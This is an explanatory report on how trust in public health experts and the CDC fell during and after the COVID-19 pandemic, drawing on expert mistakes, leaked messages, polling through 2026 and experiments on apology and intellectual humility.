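The uncertainty was real. A herd immunity threshold of 70% to 90% corresponds to an R0 between 3.3 and 10, and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said nobody knew which numbers to put in the equations. Each figure Fauci gave was defensible on its own, but by his own first account he had chosen among them partly based on polls, which gave readers reason to wonder how he had chosen his other numbers. He could have given the whole range from the start. The CDC declined to give any estimate, saying that experts did not know.

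### "NOT airborne"

On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus travelled mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground near the person who coughs them. Aerosols are smaller particles that can float in a room for hours. Keeping a distance helps against droplets, while ventilation and close-fitting masks matter much more against aerosols.

The WHO was wrong about airborne transmission and took a long time to say so. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces how its position changed. The WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, accepted in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and clearly described the virus as airborne on a web page in December 2021. The CDC posted a page accepting airborne spread in September 2020, took it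 down three days later, and acknowledged the importance of aerosols in May 2021. Neither organisation drew much attention to the change. Meanwhile, people spent time and money disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens, which do little against aerosols.

Jimenez and colleagues blame a belief that goes back to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin argued that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. He was reacting against the older theory that bad air caused most illness, and for the next five decades doctors treated airborne spread as negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease. Several of the researchers had publicly argued for airborne spread, so this is one side's history of the dispute, but the WHO later agreed with them that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

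The WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, conceded when she left in 2022 that the WHO should have called the virus airborne much earlier "based on the available evidence", according to Medical Brief's *WHO's chief scientist regrets delay in declaring SARS-CoV-2 airborne*. In partial defence, she said that experts had planned for influenza and that the WHO had recommended masks and ventilation anyway.

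Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suspects that the WHO was also trying to avoid frightening people. In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long*, Sandman (2022) recalls that politicians in the European Parliament accused the WHO of hyping a "fake pandemic" after the mild swine flu outbreak of 2009. He cites no internal documents, so this remains a guess. If he is right, one false alarm led experts to understate the next danger, which is the opposite of Ehrlich's mistake.

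Sandman also says that WHO member states rejected a recommendation to acknowledge mistakes and apologise for them. It was one of six in his wife Jody Lanard's draft of the WHO's 2005 guidelines on communicating during outbreaks, and member states adopted the other five.

Experts disagreed openly about whether COVID-19 was airborne, and the WHO confidently told the public that it was not. Later evidence disproved this claim, which made it similar to a failed forecast. Most of the experts the WHO consulted probably believed the claim, and the WHO could have avoided much of the damage by writing "most experts think" instead of "FACT".

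### Vaccines and transmission

American officials made a similar mistake about vaccines. On 29 March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that its data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". She was citing a study of nearly 4,000 health care and other front-line workers, in which two doses had cut infections by about 90%. Some vaccinated people still caught the virus, and within days the CDC said it was not clear whether they could spread it. But in May Fauci called vaccinated people a "dead end" for the virus.

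In July the CDC investigated an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, where about three-quarters of the 469 people it counted as infected were fully vaccinated. It then advised vaccinated people in much of the country to wear masks indoors again.

The main defence is that the virus changed. Against the variants of early 2021 the vaccines prevented most infections, and people who don't catch a virus can't pass it on. Delta weakened that protection, so the reversal in July was a proper response to new evidence. Omicron later weakened the protection much further. But Walensky's statement had gone too far even in March, since the original trials had tested whether vaccines prevented illness, not whether they stopped transmission. The error mattered because governments and employers had justified compulsory vaccination partly as a way to protect other people. That argument weakened as the vaccines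 became worse at stopping transmission, and people who had lost jobs for refusing vaccination had a real grievance.

### Protests and schools

In the spring of 2020, experts told Americans to avoid gatherings, and many condemned the armed demonstrators who entered Michigan's capitol to oppose stay-at-home orders. A month later, after a police officer killed George Floyd, millions marched against racism. An open letter supporting the marches, printed in full in KVIA's *Over 1,000 health professionals sign a letter saying, Don't shut down protests*, had 1,288 signatories. They described themselves as public health professionals, infectious disease professionals and "community stakeholders", so not all were experts.

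The signers recommended that marchers wear masks and keep their distance, and told health services to prepare for more infections. They argued that racism also kills people, through poorer medical care as well as police violence, so opposing it was a matter of public health. But they added that their support for the marches was not "a permissive stance on all gatherings", and that protests against stay-at-home orders were "rooted in white nationalism".

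This was policy overreach. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a march will lead to, but their expertise can't tell them whether the march is worth those infections. Someone who had missed a parent's funeral might have weighed the march against the infections differently. These experts had also judged protests by their politics, which gave conservatives a reason to think the rules had been political all along. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, warned at the time that experts' support for protests would make it harder to persuade people to avoid other activities.

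The marches probably did not spread the virus much. Johns Hopkins' *Black Lives Matter protests and COVID-19 cases* reviews a study that found 1.6 extra cases per 10,000 people in counties with protests by the third week, and no clear increase with the number of protesters. The researchers could not account for differences such as local mask rules. But if outdoor crowds were fairly safe, then so were the protests the signers opposed.

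School closures did far more harm. Nearly all American schools closed in March 2020, when nobody knew how much children spread the virus. Denmark began reopening its primary schools in April, and in June the American Academy of Pediatrics urged officials to aim to have pupils back in classrooms that autumn. Many American districts still taught remotely for much of the next school year. Between 2019 and 2022, average scores in national mathematics tests fell by five points among fourth graders and eight points among eighth graders, and several studies found larger losses where schools stayed remote longer.

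In the experts' defense, governors and school boards made most of these decisions. The political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that local party politics and the strength of teachers' unions predicted those choices better than case numbers did. In November 2020, Fauci said, "Close the bars and keep the schools open."

The CDC deserves more blame. In February 2021 it linked full reopening of schools to low local transmission and advised them to keep pupils six feet apart where possible, which many did not have room to do. Five weeks later it reduced the distance to three feet for most classrooms. Emails that came out in May showed it had adopted some wording from the American Federation of Teachers, a union with a direct interest in the rules. The CDC replied that it routinely consults groups affected by its guidance. That is true and often sensible, but in this case the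 consultation made the guidance look like the result of a negotiation.

In 2023 Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave his account of how this further case of policy overreach happened. He said that public health experts had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and "zero value" to the disruption, including to children who might never catch up.

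### Private doubts about the origin of the virus

On 17 March 2020, five virologists published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They concluded that nobody had engineered the virus and that no laboratory-based scenario was plausible. A month later Fauci cited the paper at the White House when a reporter asked about a laboratory leak.

Three years later, a Republican-controlled House subcommittee published some of the virologists' messages. Its staff had cropped the screenshots, but journalists recovered the hidden parts from the file. The Intercept's *House Republicans Accidentally Released a Trove of Damning Covid Documents* (2023) quotes the lead author, Kristian Andersen, as telling colleagues on 2 February 2020 that accidental escape was "in fact highly likely". His co-author Andrew Rambaut agreed that the coincidences smelled "really fishy", but thought they should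 say only that natural evolution was entirely plausible.

Andersen told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic that he had started with a laboratory hypothesis and then tried to disprove it, which he called "textbook science in action" (Grabien, *Scientist Who Warned Fauci About Covid Origins*). His co-author Robert Garry told the subcommittee that the paper had discussed a laboratory origin as one of three scenarios and had not ruled it out (House Select Subcommittee, *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover Up*, 2023). Both men still thought a natural origin more likely.

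What Andersen wrote later in February makes his defence unconvincing. His messages from early February alone would not, because scientists should be free to float an idea in private and drop it a week later. On 20 February, after the journal *Nature* had rejected an earlier version of the paper, he wrote to its editor that the new evidence did not help to refute a laboratory origin, which "must be considered as a serious scientific theory". The group then made the paper more dismissive of that theory and published it less than four weeks later.

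Some critics conflate a laboratory escape with an engineered virus. A natural virus can escape from a laboratory, so the virologists could consistently believe that the virus might have escaped and that nobody had engineered it. They could not so easily reconcile Andersen's email with their statement that no laboratory scenario was plausible. This gap between private and public statements was worse than the one the climate emails had revealed, because the climate scientists had not privately doubted that the world was warming, while the virologists had doubted their paper's conclusion.

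Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. The Intercept (2023) reported that Andersen had a large grant proposal awaiting Fauci's decision while he was writing the paper, and the NIH had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Andersen said the funding decision was made before the pandemic. Republicans accused Fauci and Collins of directing the paper. Democrats on the subcommittee replied that witnesses denied this and that Jeremy Farrar, a British researcher, had organised the work. The Intercept found that Farrar had asked for one change, from "unlikely" to "improbable", and that another author had mentioned "pressure from on high" without saying who it came from.

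None of this establishes where the virus came from. At the time of the July 2023 hearing, two American agencies leaned towards a laboratory origin and four towards a natural one, most with low confidence. The virologists may turn out to be right, but they told the public that the question was closer to settled than they thought it was.

### The Great Barrington emails

In October 2020, professors Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration. The declaration proposed that young and healthy people resume normal life and build up immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable. Four days later Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, emailed Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute. Collins called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick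 and devastating published take down" of the declaration's premises. The email became public in December 2021.

Collins refused to apologise and said the plan would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. He had a strong case, because the declaration did not explain convincingly how to protect old people who lived with younger ones or depended on them for care, and vaccines arrived two months later. He had also told *The Washington Post* within days that the idea was fringe and dangerous, so the emails don't show the gap between private and public views that the virologists' messages do.

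Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, controlled much of the money for American medical research, so younger scientists who agreed with the Great Barrington Declaration had an obvious reason to keep quiet after he criticized it. Experts were openly split, but he called the three professors who wrote it, all from leading universities, "fringe" without answering their argument. This helped make the professors heroes to people who already distrusted the NIH. One of the three, Jay Bhattacharya, became its director in 2025.

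### How far trust fell

The CDC suffered one of the largest measured losses of confidence. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and colleagues, 2025) reports confidence ratings from 1 to 5 by four separate samples of about 700 to 850 people, with 4 and 5 counted as high. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether people were confident that the CDC was providing trustworthy information. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 580,000 responses about doctors and hospitals. The AP-NORC Center (2023) used the General Social Survey to compare confidence in the scientific community by party.

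| Survey | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melchinger and colleagues | High confidence in the CDC | 82% (February 2020) | 56% (June 2022), 60% (September 2024) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Confidence in the CDC's information | 77% (November 2021) | 72% (September 2024) |
| Perlis and colleagues | "A lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals | 71.5% (April 2020) | 40.1% (January 2024) |
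| AP-NORC Center, Republicans | "A great deal" of confidence in the scientific community | 45% (2018) | 22% (2022) |
| AP-NORC Center, Democrats | Same | 55% (2018) | 53% (2022) |

Confidence in the CDC had already fallen to 68% by early May 2020, so more than half of the 26-point drop came within three months. By then the CDC had sent out faulty test kits in February and changed its advice on masks in April. The protest letter, the herd-immunity estimates, the claims about vaccines and the leaked messages all came later, so they can't have caused the first fall, though they may have contributed to the second. The rise from 56% to 60% was not statistically significant.

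Here too, the measured level of trust depends on the question. In January 2022, SurveyMonkey found that 53% of Americans trusted the CDC to give good guidance on COVID-19. A month later, according to CBS News' *A quarter of Americans distrust CDC recommendations, survey finds*, 74% trusted its health recommendations at least somewhat, and half of those trusted them "a great deal".

A change in the survey question may account for part of the large measured fall in trust in doctors. Until August 2022 the researchers asked whether people trusted doctors and hospitals to handle the outbreak properly, and afterwards whether people trusted them "to do what is right". When they gave 4,001 people both versions, the answers were strongly correlated (0.76), meaning that people who gave high answers to one tended to give high answers to the other. But one version could still have produced lower answers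 overall.

Many people also seem to have moved from trusting doctors and hospitals a lot to trusting them somewhat. In the spring and summer of 2023, 42% trusted them a lot, 47% somewhat, and only 3% not at all. People trusted their own doctors even more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 82% to 87% of people were confident in their own health care provider in 2021 and 2022, and 87% to 90% in 2023.

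When Perlis and colleagues asked 200 people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals for their reasons, 35% mentioned putting money before patients and 27.5% mentioned poor care. Only 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas, the category closest to the arguments about Fauci and the CDC. Party made less difference here too. Among people surveyed in 2023, about 51% of Democrats, 39% of Republicans and 36% of independents and others trusted doctors and hospitals a lot.

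### Similar mistakes in Germany

German experts made some of the same mistakes as American ones, but trust in science held up much better in Germany. The Robert Koch Institute, the country's public health agency, at first saw little use for masks among healthy people and changed its advice in early April 2020. German schools were fully or partly closed for a total of more than 30 weeks. Yet in the Science Barometer, a regular national survey, the share of Germans who trusted science and research rose from 46% in 2019 to 73% in April 2020. It was still 62% in 2022 and 56% in 2023, ten points above its 2019 level.

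Politics is a plausible explanation. Germany's main parties broadly supported the restrictions, and Chancellor Angela Merkel, a former research scientist, explained the reproduction number on television. The Alternative for Germany, a right-wing party that attacked the restrictions, won only about 10% of the vote in 2021. Most Germans therefore did not hear their own party's leaders tell them to distrust the experts. Germany also started from an unusually low figure in 2019. The survey question was about science in general, and people may have thought less of the Robert Koch Institute.

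Perlis and colleagues mention a large Chinese study in which trust in doctors, which had been low, rose markedly during the country's response to the pandemic. National health messages presented doctors as leading the fight against the virus. China's government controls the news and punishes critics, so its example is less useful to experts in democracies.

### Mistakes, misinformation and party

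On 3 April 2020 President Trump announced the CDC's new advice on masks and said in the same briefing that he did not plan to follow it. Americans heard about the reversal and received a cue from the leader of the Republican Party on the same day, so no survey can separate the two effects.

Republicans' confidence in the scientific community halved, while Democrats' rose in 2021 and then returned to about its old level. This difference suggests that political cues mattered a great deal, since Democrats should also have lost much of their trust if experts' mistakes had been enough to destroy it. Confidence in education, business, journalism and religion also slipped in the 2022 survey, as part of the general decline mentioned earlier.

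But the experts' mistakes did not affect both parties equally. The signers of the protest letter had excused protests for a cause Democrats favoured and condemned protests for one that appealed to Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to want schools open and to object to compulsory vaccination. So some of the party gap may be a response to what experts did, not only to what politicians said about them. Party cues still seem to have influenced trust in scientists and the CDC more than the experts' conduct did, given how well trust held up in Germany, but nobody has measured the two effects against each other.

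The damage from misinformation is hard to separate from the damage from real mistakes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2022) found that confidence in Fauci fell from 71% in April 2021 to 65% in January 2022, after nearly two years of what it called "withering attacks" in conservative media. Some of the attacks were made up, but others used his own words. In May 2020, a Facebook page that supported *Plandemic*, a video promoting a conspiracy theory about the virus, shared a clip from that March of Fauci advising against masks. The clip was real, but the page left out the date, so viewers could think he was still giving that advice.

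## Has trust in public health experts recovered since the pandemic?

Trust in the CDC has not recovered. It fell early in the pandemic, stayed roughly level until 2024, and fell again after critics of the old leadership took over the American health agencies in 2025. The second fall was mainly among Democrats and independents. Americans' trust in their own doctors has hardly changed since 2023.

### What the experts conceded

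In April 2022 Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, asked James Macrae, a senior official at another federal health agency, to review the CDC's work. He interviewed about 120 people. In August Walensky announced a reorganisation and admitted that "in our big moment, our performance did not reliably meet expectations". She promised that the CDC would share data faster, write plainer guidance and put less emphasis on publishing in journals.

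In the review, the CDC mostly conceded that it had been slow and confusing, and it was trying to become more competent. But many of its critics doubted its integrity, and the review did much less to address suspicions that officials had been less than fully honest about masks or had let a teachers' union influence school guidance.

Americans' opinion of the CDC barely changed between 2022 and 2024. Gallup asks whether the agency is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job. The share answering excellent or good was 41% in 2022 and 2023 and 40% in 2024, according to *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). The CDC's reorganisation may have prevented a further fall, but most people had probably never heard of it.

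The CDC had recovered fairly easily from an earlier setback. Its Gallup rating fell from 60% in 2013 to 50% in 2014, when critics attacked its handling of Ebola cases in Texas, but reached 66% by 2017. However, the Ebola scare ended within months in America, and the political parties did not spend years fighting about it.

Some officials later admitted more than the CDC had. Besides his remarks about the harms of restrictions, Francis Collins said that experts should have warned people, each time they gave advice, that it was only the best they could do for now. Critics shared the video of Collins as a confession. In January 2024 Anthony Fauci told congressional investigators that the six-foot distancing rule "sort of just appeared", and that he knew of no studies behind it. No pollster seems to have measured how these admissions affected trust.

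The main American inquiry was partisan. In its final report of December 2024, which ran to more than 500 pages, the Republican majority on the House coronavirus subcommittee condemned school closures and concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory. Democrats disputed much of the report in their own account. Congress never set up an independent commission like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

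Britain held an independent inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett. In July 2024 she found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that groupthink had weakened the advice ministers received. In November 2025 she called the government's response "too little, too late". She wrote, citing modelling, that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had already conceded that the first lockdown came a bit late.

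The House Republicans mostly faulted experts for restricting people too much, while Hallett mostly faulted the government for restricting them too late, so an apology that satisfied one audience could have angered the other. There is no sign that the British inquiry restored trust either. In the British survey described earlier, the share of people in April 2026 with a lot of trust in science was still about half its 2020 level.

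### New leaders promise to restore trust

In February 2025 the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for years, as health secretary. He oversees the CDC, the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Jay Bhattacharya took over the NIH, and Marty Makary, a surgeon who had also criticised pandemic policy, took over the FDA.

They argued that the old leadership had lost the public's trust through its own conduct and could not win it back. They had a point about Republicans, whose positive ratings of the CDC in the Gallup poll fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. The figure was 19% in 2024, after the CDC had reorganised.

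In June 2025 Kennedy replaced all 17 of the CDC's outside vaccine advisers to "re-establish public confidence", as PhillyVoice reported. He said conflicts of interest had compromised the committee. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* found later that summer that members' declared conflicts had become rare. The CDC had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, and in January 2026 it reduced that number to 11. Kennedy had said this would also rebuild trust, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*.

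Kennedy's critics replied that he had made these changes without new evidence and was putting his own beliefs ahead of the agency's scientists. Susan Monarez, whom the White House dismissed as CDC director in August 2025 after less than a month, testified that Kennedy had told her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. He denied it. BenefitsPRO (2026) reported that seven medical associations sued the CDC over the new schedule, and Axios (2026) reported that a federal judge blocked key parts of Kennedy's vaccine policy in March.

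### The second fall

Trust has fallen in every major polling series since 2024, though by widely varying amounts. The largest fall is in *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard's school of public health. The table compares it with polls by Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and KFF, a health research organisation.

| Poll | What it counts | First figure | 2024 or early 2025 | 2026 |
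|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Says the CDC is doing an excellent or good job | 64% (2019) | 40% (2024) | 26% (September) |
| KFF | Has at least a fair amount of trust in its information | 85% (2020, on the coronavirus) | above 57% (early 2025, on vaccines) | 47% (January, on vaccines) |
| Annenberg | Is confident that its information is trustworthy | 77% (November 2021, on COVID-19) | 72% (September 2024) | 61% (August) |
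| Harvard and de Beaumont | Trusts its health recommendations somewhat or a great deal | 74% (February 2022) | 77% (March 2025) | 50% (March) |

The 2026 figure is the lowest in Gallup's series, which goes back to 2003. A Pew survey taken a few weeks later asked a different question and got a less negative result. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that 47% had a favourable opinion of the CDC and 39% an unfavourable one.

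### Had trust already fallen before 2025?

In the Harvard series, trust in the CDC stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to early 2025, which on its own suggests that the pandemic did the agency little lasting harm. Gallup's series, viewed on its own, suggests that most of the damage was done by 2021.

This is partly because the surveys started at different times. Harvard's trend begins in February 2022 and Annenberg's in April 2021, so neither can show a fall in 2020. Gallup has a figure from before the pandemic, and KFF has one from the pandemic's first weeks.

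The different answer scales explain more of the gap between the polls. A person who trusts the CDC "somewhat" may also think it is doing an "only fair" job. Harvard counts that person as trusting the agency, but Gallup does not count the rating as positive. If many people went from admiring the CDC to having reservations about it, Gallup's figure would drop sharply while Harvard's would hardly change.

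After 2025, the share of people expressing strong trust again fell, while the share expressing moderate trust changed less. In the Harvard poll, the share trusting the CDC's recommendations "a great deal" fell from 38% to 12%, while the share trusting them "somewhat" went from 39% to 38%. In Annenberg's, the "very confident" share fell from 29% to 13%, while the "somewhat confident" share rose from 43% to 48%. Many people presumably moved down one level instead of losing all trust at once.

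Another problem with KFF's series is that its questions changed, as Hamel and Kearney (2026) note in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust*. The 85% in 2020 measured trust in information about a new virus, while the 47% in 2026 measured trust in information about vaccines, which had always been more contentious. So the 38-point gap is not a clean measure of lost trust.

Trust fell early in the pandemic, stayed fairly level for about three years, and then fell again. Two of the poll series began after the first fall, which helps explain why the polls seem to disagree. The second fall is well established because all four organisations found it, and the Harvard and Annenberg polls did so with comparable questions.

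### Which party trusts the CDC now

In the Harvard poll, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell in one year from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents. Among Republicans it rose from 63% to 67%. In the Gallup poll, Democrats rated the CDC 46 points higher than Republicans did in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans rated it 12 points higher than Democrats did.

The polls do not even agree on which party trusts the CDC more.

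| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: excellent or good job | 20% | 32% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont: trusts its health recommendations | 34% | 67% |
| KFF: trusts its vaccine information | 55% | 43% |

The order of the questions may have widened the gap in the Harvard poll. In *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre, said that two questions about the periods before and during the Trump administration came first, which she thought made partisan answers more likely. The subject may also matter, since many Democrats who dislike how Kennedy runs the CDC may still accept much of its vaccine information.

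This reversal is strong evidence that trust in the CDC follows party lines, since Republicans lost trust under one set of leaders and Democrats lost it under those leaders' opponents. Annenberg's figure had already fallen from 72% to 67% by February 2025, before Kennedy had changed any vaccine recommendations, so some people seem to have reacted to the election itself. But the Harvard poll found no such drop a month later.

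Party loyalty can't explain the whole decline. In the Harvard poll, trust fell by 30 points among independents, who have no party leader to follow. Among Republicans, trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell from 51% in April 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. Kennedy's decisions probably reduced trust in the agency among people who had not already sided with the Democrats.

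### Did the new leaders restore trust?

In August 2026 Kennedy said that "we are actually restoring faith in the public health agencies", but polls of the whole public contradict this claim. There is some support for it among Republicans, whose positive ratings in the Gallup poll rose from 19% in 2024 to 32% in 2026, though that is still less than half the 2019 level.

The new vaccine schedule was the clearest test, because Kennedy had predicted its effect. Among people who had heard about the schedule, 53% told KFF it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more, CIDRAP reports. Even supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement split almost evenly, with 28% trusting the agencies more and 27% less (KFF, 2026).

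Asked about the FDA's loss of trust in 2025, Makary cited the fall in trust in doctors and hospitals that Perlis and colleagues had measured, implying that the agencies were part of a wider decline. But that study's data ended in January 2024, a year before the new leaders took over. The Annenberg centre replied that trust in health care providers had been fairly flat since 2023, both in its own data and in the data Makary cited.

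A general distrust of government is a better excuse for the CDC, and could account for part of its decline. Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports that trust in all three branches was at a record low in Gallup's autumn poll. *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a September survey also found more distrust of federal information than a few years earlier on non-medical subjects such as elections and foreign affairs. But in Atske's figures, 72% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the National Weather Service and only 13% an unfavourable one, so a federal scientific agency can remain popular with both parties.

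In the Harvard poll, 90% supported the new leaders' recommendation to avoid or sharply limit sugar and highly processed food. The agencies still lost standing, and in the same poll 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced health recommendations too much.

### Doctors, local departments and medical associations

In August 2026, 87% of Americans were confident that their own doctor or other primary care provider gave trustworthy information about public health, compared with 88% two years earlier. The gap between confidence in these providers and in the three federal agencies grew from 14–16 points to 26–28, entirely because confidence in the agencies fell.

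Local and state health departments did less well. In the Harvard poll, trust in local departments' recommendations fell from 82% to 70%, and trust in state departments' recommendations fell from 80% to 66%. Both are now trusted much more than the CDC, but they lost trust even though they did not write the new vaccine schedule. Some people may not distinguish between levels of government, or may assume that local officials pass on federal advice.

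Medical associations now compete with the CDC as sources of health advice. When the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn in December 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans whose recommendation they would accept if the two disagreed about this vaccine. The survey found that 42% would accept the academy's and 11% the CDC's. Another 32% were unsure and 16% would accept neither, so nearly half did not choose either organization.

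The academy can publish a schedule, but it can't run a national system for tracking disease. It may also come to look partisan. Kennedy has accused it of taking money from vaccine manufacturers, and several states with Democratic governors have worked together to issue their own vaccine advice. Individual paediatricians have the advantage of being trusted by most parents, including those who support Kennedy's movement. KFF found that 81% of these supporters trusted their child's paediatrician on vaccines, compared with 88% of other parents.

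People also kept their beliefs about vaccines when they stopped trusting the CDC. In January 2026, 81% were confident that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is safe for children. KFF (2026) reported that confidence in long-standing childhood vaccines was still high in both parties in October, though about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier.

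### Agency leaders and career scientists

In Annenberg's February 2026 survey, 67% of respondents were confident in career scientists at the health agencies and 43% in the agencies' leaders. Confidence in the agencies themselves was 60% to 62%, perhaps because people had both groups in mind. The 24-point gap is probably too large to come from wording alone, though "career scientists" may sound more flattering than "leaders".

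In the same survey, 54% said they had been confident in Fauci when he was in office, compared with 38% for Kennedy now. This only weakly vindicates Fauci, because people remember him less favourably than they rated him in the centre's polls at the time.

A profession can therefore keep much of its credibility after its institution has lost a good deal of its own, but it may lose its means of being heard. Erica Schwartz became the CDC's director in August 2026 after promising senators that she would "never betray the science" (Cameron, *Trump's latest CDC chief pick commits to 'never betray the science'*, 2026). Within a month, Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Kennedy had asked her to remove two measles deaths from the CDC's online count. The next update omitted them, with a note that the available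 information did not establish whether measles had caused or contributed to the deaths.

In November, CDC Director Erica Schwartz acknowledged that employees' trust was at an "all-time low" (Heckman, *CDC director acknowledges employee trust is at an ‘all-time low’*, 2026). CDC scientists had begun sending urgent findings to outside medical journals, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP interview with CDC Director Erica Schwartz* (2026).

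## What do experiments show about how experts lose and regain trust?

Experiments suggest that experts can lose trust quickly by claiming certainty or taking sides in an election, and gain only a little by admitting doubt. Polls could not show whether Francis Collins's admissions or the CDC's reorganisation restored any trust, because too much else was happening. Experimenters give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same message, so a clear difference in trust between the groups most likely comes from the message. However, the message is usually short and the expert is usually invented.

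### Apology and denial

In the best-known experiment on repairing trust, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students on business courses to imagine hiring an accountant for a senior tax job. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told a candidate that people at her last firm said she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In one version she had not known the tax code well enough, which put her competence in doubt, and in the other she had done it deliberately, which put her integrity in doubt. She then either apologised and promised not to do it again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

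Apologies generally worked better than denials when the accusation was about competence, and denials worked better when it was about integrity. Kim and colleagues think this is because people judge a single act differently in the two cases. Good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to do better is believable. But people assume that honest accountants never cheat, so admitting to one fraud convinces them that the accountant is dishonest. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give the bad act more weight than any later repentance.

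Whether the response suited the accusation affected students' opinions of the candidate's honesty much more than their decisions about her. It explained about 19% of the variation in how honest she seemed, but only 4% of the variation in whether students would hire her and 2% in how much responsibility they would give her (the squares of the standardised coefficients, 0.44, 0.20 and 0.14). It made no detectable difference to how competent she seemed.

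Later experiments have partly supported the result. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli and colleagues cite several experiments on trust between individuals that found the same pattern, and their own experiment found that denial also worked better than apology for companies accused of dishonesty. But a pilot experiment about a fictional sports figure did not find it. In another experiment, investors were more vengeful towards a company that apologised for misreporting its accounts, but less inclined to avoid one that apologised for embezzlement. Both offences concern integrity, so the distinction between competence and integrity may be too coarse to predict how people will react.

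Guilty experts still have a reason not to deny an accusation, because evidence such as their emails may later be published. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues told participants afterwards whether the candidate had done what she was accused of. Trust recovered better if she had apologised and turned out to be guilty, or had denied it and turned out to be innocent.

### Arrogance costs more than humility earns

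Unlike the accountant, who was answering an accusation, a scientist can admit a weakness before anyone else finds it. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) had 288 German speakers read an interview with an invented psychologist about one of his old studies. In one version he said he now had doubts and considered the findings preliminary, in another he said he had no doubts and considered them definite, and in a neutral version he said neither.

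Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) tested how intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own knowledge may be limited or wrong, affects trust in scientists (*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*). Three of their experiments used articles about fictional scientists. In one, a colleague described the scientist as either "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" or not afraid to assert what she knew.

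| Experiment | Scientist seems certain or arrogant | Neutral version | Scientist seems humble or self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenmüller and colleagues: integrity and goodwill, out of 6 | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Koetke and colleagues, long COVID (317 people): trust, out of 7 | 5.62 | 6.17 | 6.43 |
| Koetke and colleagues, talking across political divides (369 people): trust, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.98 | 6.46 |
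| Koetke and colleagues, diet and climate (371 people): trust, out of 7 | 5.30 | not tested | 6.28 |

In all three comparisons with a neutral version, arrogance lowered trust more than humility raised it. The drop was statistically significant each time, but the rise was significant only in the experiment on political divides. Humility also had some effect on behaviour. In the diet experiment, 36% of people asked for more information after reading about a humble scientist, compared with 21% after reading about an arrogant one.

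Scientists may find it harder to show humility themselves than to have a colleague vouch for it. In Koetke and colleagues' last experiment, 679 people read an interview in which a scientist discussed the benefits of taking a break from social media. Trust was about the same when the scientist expressed humility as in the neutral version, but it was already above 6 out of 7 and had little room to rise. Belief in the research fell from 5.39 to 5.02 when the scientist described the limits of the methods, and to 4.89 when the scientist described those of the results. It hardly changed when the scientist talked about updating beliefs and sharing credit.

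Koetke and colleagues say that describing the limits backfired. But readers who learn that a study has weaknesses should believe it a little less. A drop in belief is a problem only if it is larger than the weaknesses justify, which the experiment didn't measure.

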